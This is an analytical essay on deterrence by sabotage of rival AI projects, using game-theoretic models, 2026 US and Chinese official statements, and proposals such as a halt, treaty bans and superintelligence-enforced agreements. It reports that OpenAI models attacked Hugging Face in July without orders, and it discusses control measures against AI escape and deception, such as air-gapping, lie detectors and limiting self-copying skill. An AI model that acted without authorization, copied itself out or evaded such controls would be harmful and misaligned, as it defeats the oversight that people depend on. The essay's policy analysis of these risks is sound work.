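Two well-known models from game theory could apply to sabotage, and they predict different dangers. One is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur scores 5 and its victim 0. If they play once, both sabotage, because sabotage gives each state a higher score whatever the other does. Root (2026) reaches this result for the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

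If the game is repeated, fear of future retaliation can deter both sides from sabotage. A state that sabotages today gains 2 immediately, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by sabotaging it from then on. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance of another round each time. In ordinary years the two states might put that chance at 90%. But if one of them thinks that a recursion has a 60% chance of settling the rivalry this year, the chance of another round is only 40%, which is too low to sustain restraint when it is most needed. Root likewise finds that repeated play and the possibility of pre-emption add instability.

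In the game of chicken, two drivers steer at each other, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. Here the builder stands firm by continuing its project, and its rival stands firm by attacking it. Suppose each state gets 3 if both give way, a state that stands firm alone gets 5 while the other gets 1, and each loses 20 if both stand firm. Each state would like to convince the other that it will not back down. If neither can, then in the equilibrium where both choices are equally good for each state, each stands firm about 9% of the time, and they collide about once in 130 encounters.

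Secret sabotage resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because being the only victim is worse than a mutual campaign of hacking. That game predicts frequent sabotage, and the remedy is to detect it and keep the rivalry going long enough for retaliation to matter. An open attack on a nuclear power resembles chicken, which predicts rare but disastrous collisions, most likely when both governments have promised their publics not to yield. As states climb MAIM's escalation ladder, they move from the first game to the second, and a government that has learned to answer every hack with another could be badly prepared to give way when it should.

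A shared fear of losing control can make restraint easier in both games. If a lone saboteur expected its own unopposed project to end in disaster, its payoff could fall from 5 to 2, and it would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did. Root suggests that shared risks such as misaligned AI could make cooperation possible. A separate prisoner's dilemma model from RAND implies that states will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge" of the global risks. This condition is demanding because each government must see the danger, know that the other sees it, and know that the other knows this.

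### The authors' reply and its baseline

Hendrycks and Khoja give the RAND researchers the same answer they give Arnold, that these dangers come from the race itself. "If states are rational, and if cooperative measures are not implemented, escalation is unavoidable," they write. MAIM's escalation ladder, talks and inspections are meant to be those cooperative measures. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommended in 2025 that states build datacenters far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

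Some of these measures could also encourage attacks. If an attack on a remote datacenter would kill almost nobody, the victim has less reason to start a war over it, but the attacker also has less reason to hold back. In the game of chicken above, cutting the loss from a collision from 20 to 4 raises the chance that each side stands firm from 9% to 29%. Collisions become about eleven times as common, and the expected loss from them roughly doubles. Real governments do not calculate like this, and saving lives is worthwhile in itself. Still, remote sites would make war less likely only if the fall in retaliation outweighed any rise in attacks. Talks about red lines help a builder avoid an attack without making one less risky for the attacker.

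The dispute also depends on what each side takes as the alternative to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with a race in which states already want to attack each other's projects and have no rules for doing so. Rules and talks are very likely an improvement on that. Mazarr compares threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, and Frelinger and Mueller compare them with a more resilient AI industry. Next to either alternative, a standing threat of sabotage looks like an added danger. MAIM can also be compared with a world in which most governments have not seriously considered attacking datacenters, where publicising it could create the expectation of attack that it is supposed to manage.

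These comparisons rest on different views of how frightened states will be. If governments will come to fear superintelligence as a threat to their survival whatever anyone writes, Hendrycks and Khoja have chosen the right baseline. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger describes "self-induced fears" about AGI, and Mueller warns against treating the competition as a race that one state must win. If the fear comes partly from the way people talk about AI, it can be reduced, but building a deterrence regime around it could make it permanent.

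Mueller and Hendrycks and colleagues also draw different lessons from the Cold War. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear weapons, and Mueller says that crises became less intense in the later 1960s, when the weapons were more likely to survive. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the benefits of leaving cities exposed. The two lessons are compatible, since peace was safer when each side's cities were exposed but its weapons were not. But it is unclear whether a datacenter is more like a city or a weapon. An ordinary datacenter is an economic asset, like a city. One that is about to produce decisive weapons is more like an undefended bomber base, which its owner may hurry to use before somebody destroys it.

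### The justification for a strike

How a victim responds to sabotage will depend partly on whether it and other countries think the attack was justified. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and many governments think this right also covers an attack that is about to happen. A rival's research project is a weaker justification for using force. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, it said it was acting to prevent a future atomic bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

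Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and think that once experts grasp the danger of superintelligence, states will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's bid for it. Opinion could also turn against sabotage. When the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked it for discussing military strikes on Chinese datacenters. The newspaper's article, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also warns that any country's chip plants, power grids or communications hubs could become a "strategic threat" in the same way. Global Times is an interested party, and its account of the report is hostile. But its warning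 about other countries' infrastructure could persuade countries outside the rivalry that have datacenters of their own.

An attack meant to stop an AI from escaping human control should be less likely to lead to war than one meant to stop a rival from using AI to dominate others, if other countries believe the explanation. Preventing an escape benefits every country, including the allies of the country building the AI. The attacker can also ask for less, since the builder could restore human supervision without giving up its AI industry or admitting defeat. An attack to prevent domination mostly protects the attacker and its allies. The builder's allies would probably see it as an attempt to hold back a successful competitor, and the builder would have to choose between permanent inferiority and a fight.

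The builder would have good reason to doubt an attacker that claims to fear an accident, because the attacker also gains when the builder falls behind and could be using safety as an excuse. The claim would be much more credible if the attacker had already stopped its own automated research, let foreign experts inspect its laboratories, and offered the builder the same terms before attacking.

Fear of an accident is also harder to justify with evidence than fear of domination. A government that fears domination can cite its rival's military plans and public boasts about winning the race, while one that fears an accident has to show that the builder would have lost control of systems that did not yet exist. The builder's scientists would deny it, and a successful attack would prevent the disaster that could have proved them wrong. An international panel could judge the evidence beforehand,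 but it would need access to the project and several weeks, and a fast recursion might not allow either.

The preventive-war problem is different when a rival fears an accident rather than domination. A builder's promise not to exploit its power is hard to believe, because once it succeeds it will have every reason to break the promise. A rival can more easily believe that the builder intends to keep its AI under control, since the builder will also suffer if it fails, but doubts that it is able to. This doubt is closer to another cause of war in Fearon's 1995 article, private information that states have reasons to misrepresent. A builder knows about its own near-accidents and would rather hide them. Publishing them could reassure a rival that feared an accident, provided the builder also showed how it had fixed the faults. But a rival that feared domination would learn from the same reports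 how advanced the systems were, and might decide to attack sooner.

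## Whether governments fear rival AI projects, and for which reason

A government will attack a rival's AI project, or hold back its own for fear of attack, only if its leaders take the danger seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to. Statements by officials in Washington and Beijing in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether they do, and which danger they have in mind.

### The foresight objection

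Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently regard training an AI as ordinary business and firing missiles at a datacenter as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start seeing the largest training runs as something close to an act of war. A state would have to know that its rival was about to dominate it and be willing to risk war to prevent that. Wildeford and Delaney think this requires very high confidence in what superintelligence could do. The United States might therefore gain a decisive advantage because China did not understand what was happening, and American leaders could make the same mistake about China.

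They also see two ways the threat could fail even if one side does understand. Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, or a president might believe it and still refuse to negotiate because opponents would accuse him of giving in to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute a similar doubt about foresight to Abecassis and reply that security agencies are already alert. They argue that spies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, and military hackers little excuse to prepare attacks on datacenters, because this is their job even when little is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja add that many American analysts already know the argument about superintelligence, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts know less.

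There is public evidence for the claim about spying. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Distilling means training a model on the answers of a better one. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. To do this, the agencies must be watching China's AI industry closely.

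The evidence that governments are preparing attacks is less direct. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. These rehearsals did not target AI projects, but datacenters would be a familiar kind of target for a state that rehearses attacks on power grids.

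Chinese analysts have also written publicly about American progress. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), by Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Li warned that such breakthroughs might intensify geopolitical competition.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is more convincing about agencies than about the leaders who give them orders. Suppose there is a 90% chance that spies notice a rival's recursion, a 50% chance that leaders then accept that it threatens their country's survival, and a 50% chance that they then order sabotage. The chance of a response is about 23%. Perfect spying would raise it only to 25%, while a 90% chance of convincing the leaders would raise it to about 40%. Wildeford and Delaney's doubt is mostly about the leaders,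 so statements by presidents and ministers are a better test of it than the actions of their agencies.

### The American position

On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins". He said of calls for guardrails that negative forces were bringing up things that would never happen. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, recounts the exchange in an opinion article very critical of Trump. The next day Trump said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. His vice president, JD Vance, compared AI companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

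The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had set out the same aim. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

A Chinese official could quote these documents as evidence of what the 2025 paper calls an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The Common Dreams article makes that connection, and complains that Trump treats the Manhattan Project as a programme to copy when Schmidt and his co-authors meant it as a warning. But the Genesis Mission, which the order launches, aims to speed up scientific research with AI. Leading the world in technology is also a much smaller ambition than a strategic monopoly, and governments routinely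 promise it to their voters.

In his remark, Trump treats dominance more as a prize to win than as a danger to fear. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion, Kluth thinks that each side has a reason to keep going, because Trump believes he is slightly ahead and Beijing, slightly behind, would lose if it eased off. If Trump means what he said, he agrees with *Superintelligence Strategy* that the winner of the race gains enormously, but rejects its claim that the winner might lose control.

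A leader with these beliefs is hard to deter. In the earlier example, sabotage had to work more than 91% of the time to deter a state from racing for a prize worth 100. For a prize worth 1,000, it would have to work more than 99% of the time. Such a leader would also have a strong motive to sabotage a rival about to win. That motive is stronger in Beijing, because Trump thinks he is ahead.

### The Chinese security ministry

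Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, runs its foreign intelligence and secret police. On 13 September 2026, the day of Trump's remark, he published an article about AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, in the translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. He then listed six risks, detailed in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

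| Risk | What Chen describes | Kind of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and AI-written rumours against the Communist Party | Misuse |
| Cyberattack | American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make hacking faster and cheaper | Attack |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign spies mine data, and Chinese users give secrets to foreign AI | Attack and misuse |
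| Technological monopoly | Some countries use export controls and closed models to hold others back | Dominance |
| Social order | Algorithms are opaque, and it is unclear who is responsible for automated decisions | Domestic regulation |
| Warfare | Whoever senses, judges and strikes more precisely controls the battlefield | Dominance |

None of the six dangers on Chen's list is an AI that escapes human control. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) contrasts the list with the American debate, which has focused on loss of control and threats to humanity. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, relaying the Financial Times, adds that the ministry neither warned of human extinction nor asked Chinese companies to slow down.

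The two risks that concern dominance are also milder than the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Chen's complaint about technological monopoly is that Chinese firms cannot buy the best chips. He did not name the United States, but Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部部长陈一新提AI六大风险* treats the passage as criticism of it. His warfare risk is closer to theirs, since he thinks AI can decide who has the initiative in battle, but an advantage in battle is much less than the ability to nullify another country's nuclear weapons.

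Chen's clearest fear is of what American AI can already do, though Martin points out that he did not accuse anyone of using the two models he named against China. This fear gives a state little reason for a maiming attack, because damaging a datacenter would not remove a hacking tool that its owner had already copied elsewhere. A better response is to repair the software the tool would attack. The fear might become a reason for sabotage if Beijing expected the next model to be much more dangerous and could still stop its training.

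The minister's recommendations are defensive, at least as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports them. He asked for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, new laws, and more research into chips and software. He also opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers".

Suppose Beijing holds these views and thinks the Americans have a 90% chance of keeping control. It puts the harm of an American lead at 30, compared with 80 for a state that expects subjugation. In the earlier model, with the other values unchanged, sabotage would avert an expected harm of about 5.6. That is more than Beijing would lose from a covert operation (2) but less than it would lose from an open attack (10). Officials who thought this way would spy, steal and perhaps tamper, but would avoid the upper steps of the escalation ladder.

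Infobae calls Chen's article the most detailed and senior statement so far of how Beijing sees the security risks of AI, but the danger at the centre of the 2025 paper is hard to find in it. A published article is not a full guide to what a spy chief believes. Chen was writing for Chinese officials, who put the Party's safety first, and he may have discussed superintelligence elsewhere or in secret.

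Other Chinese officials have played down American fears. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked whether Chinese AI threatened the United States, said "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make cooperation on regulation harder. Infobae quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who expected Beijing to enter AI safety talks "through a lens of rivalry" and never to give up its political security for an agreement.

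### Whether the 2026 incidents changed official reasoning

In early August, more than a month before Chen's article appeared, his ministry posted on WeChat about the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out without anyone ordering it. The ministry described the incident as an AI out of control and warned that the consequences would be unthinkable if the danger spread to government, finance or energy. The state portal China.com.cn carried the post, listed under its editor's name as 李 (2026), *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做*.

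Chinese intelligence officials can therefore recognise even a temporary loss of control, but they drew a competitive lesson from this one. The post called closed models black boxes and noted that the investigators had ended up relying on a Chinese open model. It then advised readers to keep secrets out of AI tools and to avoid foreign ones of unclear origin. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported a similar warning from the ministry in June, to developers, about grey-market services that give access to foreign models. Both times the ministry urged people in China to be careful with foreign AI and did not suggest acting against the companies that make it.

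The Cyberspace Administration has paid more attention to loss of control. A day after Chen's article appeared, it released a new version of its non-binding AI governance framework, which concentrates on autonomous agents and lists "loss of control" as a core risk, according to Martin. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the agency has also recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. On this evidence, Chinese regulators treat loss of control as a problem with AI in China, while the security ministry treats American AI mainly as a tool for hostile actors. The safety argument for deterrence depends on Chinese officials fearing that an American laboratory could lose control of its AI.

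The July incident did not visibly change what President Trump said. He dismissed the warnings in September, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking his own industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both supported Amodei. Trump's administration has nevertheless set up a "Superintelligence Force", which Lee and Hedlin say is working on ways for companies to report breaches, cyberattacks and other AI incidents to the government.

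The effect of the incident is hard to separate from that of other events in the same weeks, when industry leaders were asking for regulation and both governments were preparing for a summit. The incident probably helped to put accidents on the official agenda. There is much less evidence that it made either government fear an accident in the other's projects, although Chinese officials had one ready-made opportunity to express such a fear in August.

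### The incident channel and the dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 and 25 September 2026. They signed no formal agreement on AI, but American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting, according to the Institute for Security and Technology article *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments then published separate accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both describe a bilateral channel for incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November or earlier.

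The White House called this the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The American name does not show that Washington expects superintelligence in the sense of the 2025 paper, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his officials now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, including chatbots. The term's appearance in American statements is therefore weak evidence that officials fear superintelligence.

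Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans more fully in a November speech. The dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes him. The channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's account based on the official text. Bessent said the governments were still creating the channel.

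This kind of channel mainly addresses uncontrolled AI. A government whose models had escaped could warn the other side, which might otherwise take the resulting cyberattack for a deliberate one. The warning would be most convincing if it came before the victim noticed anything, since a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation afterward.

The American government may not know enough to send a warning in time. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord on superintelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, does not require them to notify regulators either. The government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its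 companies, but it divides AI supervision among several bodies and has no central institute for AI safety. These gaps also weaken the claim that governments are alert to the danger. A government that relies on voluntary reports to learn about accidents at home will find it hard to judge how close a foreign laboratory is to one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take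 part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words beside Xinhua's, which are broader and do not mention the armed forces.

The agreement on military decisions covers how each state uses its AI, so it would not restrain a laboratory in which AIs designed their own successors, as long as people still gave the orders to fire. The 2026 incidents cannot fully explain the agreement, since Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's wording in Shenzhen would cover AIs designing their successors, but he stated only a principle and did not say how either country would apply it.

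The meeting produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November has taken place. Russia is not part of the dialogue, although Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen that day for a three-way meeting. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as the sort of state that might prefer preventive war.

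### Public threats and secret plans

In these statements, as the press reported them, Trump, Vance, Bessent, Xi and Chen did not endorse, reject or threaten sabotage of AI projects. The statements are a small sample of what the two governments say about AI, so another official or a legislator may have taken a position. Global Times, a state newspaper, came closest to a rejection when it attacked talk of striking Chinese datacenters, but that was not a government statement.

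The two governments' public threats are about trade. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China also has a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, all used in chipmaking, to the United States, but had suspended it until late November. Export controls can slow a rival's AI industry, as sabotage would, with far less risk of war. They also show that the American government will act openly to hold back Chinese AI, which counts against the view that states would do nothing while a rival advances. But a government with this option may see less need for sabotage, at least until it fears that a rival is only months from superintelligence.

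The lack of public threats is very weak evidence against secret plans. Beijing routinely denies conducting any cyberattacks, and no government announces a plan that depends on surprise. Suppose a state with plans to sabotage a rival's AI would threaten it publicly 5% of the time, and a state without them would do so as a bluff 1% of the time. An observer who initially put the chance of plans at 50% and then heard no threat should lower it only to 49%.

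Silence matters a great deal for deterrence, however, because a plan cannot deter a builder that does not suspect it. American companies already expect Chinese spies and hackers, so they may suspect that someone could damage their work, but MAIM requires them to expect an attack if they automate their research. One government could have warned the other privately, and Wildeford and Delaney's point about blackmail implies that the government receiving the warning would have a reason to keep it quiet.

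They could have that conversation in the new dialogue. So far its announced topics are shared risks, testing and incidents, which suit governments that want to avoid an accident or a misunderstanding. To discuss red lines as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, each government would first have to admit that it might attack the other's laboratories, which would be hard to say to a partner in a safety dialogue.

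## How the standoff is meant to end, and the strategies proposed in its place

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and they sketch a way out that ends with several states building a superintelligence together. Other authors would replace the standoff with a treaty, mutual restraint or better defences. The proposals differ widely on how to handle an AI that escapes control.

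### The way out

The standoff is meant to start easing with inspections, which a country accepts because it wants more capable AI without being sabotaged. Meanwhile, ordinary AI spreads through the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect leaders who profit from this growth to see more value in trade, and think relations between the powers could then relax. After that, a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could go ahead, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

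*Superintelligence Strategy* gives this last stage a single sentence, and does not say who would supervise the project, who could stop it, or how the partners would settle a disagreement about safety. The nearest model in the paper is a "CERN for AI", an international consortium like the European physics laboratory, which it classes as a variant of the monopoly strategy. The paper compares this idea to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. It also notes that policymakers have shown less interest in the consortium. Ending MAIM therefore seems to require an institution much like the one the paper passes over as a starting point. These positions are consistent if years of inspections and rising incomes change what governments will accept, but the threat of sabotage could also leave governments more suspicious.

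The joint project would also do what MAIM exists to prevent. Joint supervision would make the AI safer only if the supervisors could understand the work and were willing to stop it.

### What would make a recursion controllable

Hendrycks and colleagues call a recursion "currently ill-advised", but they list safeguards for one. Developers would shape each AI's values and abilities, for example by limiting its hacking skill so that it could not easily copy itself to other computers. They would cut the datacenter off from outside networks and tell the AIs little about their situation, making it harder for the AIs to plan against the developers. Lie detectors would look for signs of deception, AIs would check each other's code, and forecasting systems would estimate the chance that the safeguards fail in the next round. People would review the work as a last safeguard.

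The safeguards would have to improve as quickly as the AIs, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AIs to do some of the safety research. The supervisors would then depend partly on the systems they were trying to control. Human review avoids this problem but is slow. Suppose the AIs did ten years of ordinary research in one year and people needed three more to review it thoroughly. The work would take four years, so the recursion would run at 2.5 times the ordinary speed instead of ten times. A partner that secretly skipped the review could finish three years earlier, so each partner would have a strong incentive to cheat.

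"Low risk tolerance" also needs a number. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to stay near Compton's limit of three in a million. If a recursion ran through 20 generations of AI and each carried a 1% risk of escape, the total risk would be about 18%. To keep the total within Compton's limit, each generation's risk would have to be below about one in seven million. Testing could not easily establish this. Even a million independent trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per trial was below about three in a million, and nobody could safely run that many trials on the later stages of a recursion. A project could meet such a standard only if its scientists understood the AIs well enough to predict their behaviour.

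That understanding would take time. Suppose a recursion today had an 80% chance of escaping control, and each year of serious safety research halved the risk. The risk would fall to 1% in a little over six years and to Compton's limit in about 18. If states put in half the effort and progress were half as fast, it would take about 13 and 36 years. On these invented figures, a standoff that lasted only "some years" could make a recursion much safer, but not nearly as safe as Hendrycks and colleagues want.

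MAIM alone does not ensure that anyone uses the time this way. The appendix to the 2025 paper proposes measuring deterrence by the number of critical software flaws that a state could use to maim a major AI project. It proposes measuring safety in a recursion by the share of computing power spent on improving safeguards, and by the risk of human extinction that the project tolerates. But it sets no target for either, and a state can be excellent at deterrence while spending almost nothing on safety.

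Delay could also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, presents this as an argument for racing. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have powerful AI to study, and advanced systems could do some of the research. The argument has some force for problems that appear only in more capable systems. It is weaker while safeguards for existing systems remain unreliable, because researchers can work on those safeguards without building new systems.

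Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise a more basic difficulty. They belong to a MIRI team that studies how governments could restrict AI. One future they consider is close to the ending proposed in the 2025 MAIM paper: the United States and China slowly advance their AI while monitoring each other, and eventually develop superintelligence. They write that it is "very unclear how this ends". They argue that an agreement forbidding misaligned AI but allowing general progress would be impossible at present, because scientists cannot reliably tell the two apart. Supervisors could see what the project was doing and still not know when to stop it.

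### An international halt

Barnett and Scher would prefer states to stop before they reach this point. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments could build it before they agree on how great the danger is. The next step would be a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until scientists had good reason to think they could resume safely. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.

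They compare the halt with three other futures. "Threat of Sabotage" is a regime like MAIM. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control everyone else's AI. "Light-Touch" is similar to the present, with companies in charge. The table gives their risk ratings. "Lock-in" means that a harmful condition, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

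| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think the threat of sabotage carries less risk of losing control of AI than the present course, because it slows development, but more risk of war. They are unsure whether such a regime is likely or how stable it would be. For it to last, each state must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project in less than the "breakout time", the time a rival needs to move secretly from permitted AI to a decisive advantage. States could watch each other more closely, or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling datacenters and chip plants. The second method has precedents in the nuclear reductions under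 the START treaties and in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers destroyed existing warships. Barnett and Scher point out that a sabotage regime with both measures would be close to an Off Switch.

Even if the standoff were stable and both countries credibly gave up any attempt at a decisive advantage, they might still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher therefore conclude that every path except the Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think it would probably lead to human extinction.

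Barnett and Scher's ratings are judgements, and their low risk ratings for a halt apply only to one that works. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. Suppose the chance of losing control is 5% under a working halt, 30% under a working standoff and 60% on the present course, and that any failed attempt returns the world to the present course. If a standoff has a 70% chance of working, trying for one leaves a 39% risk of losing control. Trying for a halt is better only if it has more than a 38% chance of working. Someone who shares all of Barnett and Scher's views on alignment could therefore still choose MAIM if a halt seemed politically hopeless. The choice is less stark in practice, because they treat a standoff as one possible route to an Off Switch.

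Barnett and Scher of MIRI leave open what would follow a halt, but they mention a single collaborative project similar to CERN. Their strategy and MAIM could therefore end in the same kind of institution. Barnett and Scher would require safe methods before the project starts, while the 2025 paper on MAIM describes a project begun when relations are good and asks for caution as it proceeds.

### Treaty bans and their enforcement

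In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international treaty prohibiting superintelligence. He sees no technical solution in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people, and cites Dario Amodei's estimate that scientists understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in "any actor, including itself" building such a system. He thinks a balance between rivals would not be enough, because two countries with equally uncontrollable AIs would both be in danger.

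Whether a ban is in a country's own interest depends on how likely its government thinks it is to keep control of a superintelligence, and how bad it thinks an escape would be. Suppose it values a superintelligence under its control at 100 and counts an escape as a loss of 1,000. Building one is then worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control is above about 91%. If it counts an escape as a loss of only 100, the threshold is 50%. A government that shares Miotti's view of the technology would gladly sign a ban. One that trusts its engineers to keep control would sign only if it feared what its rivals might build.

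Miotti says countries could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build superintelligence. He wants them to act soon, because better algorithms and chips may eventually make such projects too small to monitor. He compares the ban to nuclear nonproliferation, which once looked equally unlikely, and notes that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But a ban would have to work better than nonproliferation has, because nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The world has survived because they have not used them, whereas under Miotti's assumptions a single superintelligence could be fatal whether or not anyone chose to use it.

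His support is broader than that of most arms-control campaigns. In autumn 2025 Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, joined leading AI scientists in calling for a prohibition. But most of his supporters do not currently run governments.

Hendrycks and colleagues would object that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". If they are right, a ban and MAIM could complement each other. The threat of sabotage would enforce the treaty more strongly than sanctions, and the treaty would set a safety-based condition for sabotage that also applied to the states that wrote it.

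Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closest to this combination. In their account, deterrence could give states more time, and cooperation could help them achieve more in that time, for instance through joint research on safety techniques and shared testing standards. But they warn that too much hostility could undermine cooperation. They call cooperation "robustly promising" and leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all.

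They support this with payoff tables. In the first, which represents the view of people who favour racing, each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone scores 4 and the other gets nothing, so racing is always better. Once they account for the dangers of racing, the doubtful prize and the benefits of cooperation, mutual restraint scores 5, racing alone 3, and a mutual race 1. A state then does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care only about the order of the scores, so that threshold is just an illustration. They admit that an agreement would need very strong enforcement, perhaps against even small violations, and that few people have made concrete proposals for it.

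### Punishment by the superintelligence

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, published in October, Manheim (2026) proposes an unusual way to enforce AI agreements. Countries and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks one should lose more than they gained by it, but they would not have to do the punishing. A future superintelligence would learn of this agreement, probably from its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it could punish the people who had cheated to build it, or refuse to reward them. Countries and companies would therefore have a reason not to cheat, even if they expected to succeed in building a superintelligence.

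The punishment has to exceed the gain partly because the cheat might not be caught. If the AI had only a 50% chance of discovering the violation, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating.

Manheim's proposal requires no inspectors, and he thinks it requires far less unanimity than other proposals. How much it would deter a builder depends on what sort of AI the builder expects. Suppose a builder gains 100 from a superintelligence that simply obeys it and loses 100 if the AI escapes. Without the agreement, the builder would also gain 100 from a fair-minded AI, but under the agreement it would lose 50.

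| Chance of an obedient AI | Chance of a fair-minded AI | Chance of escape | Value of cheating without the agreement | Value with the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 60 | 0 |

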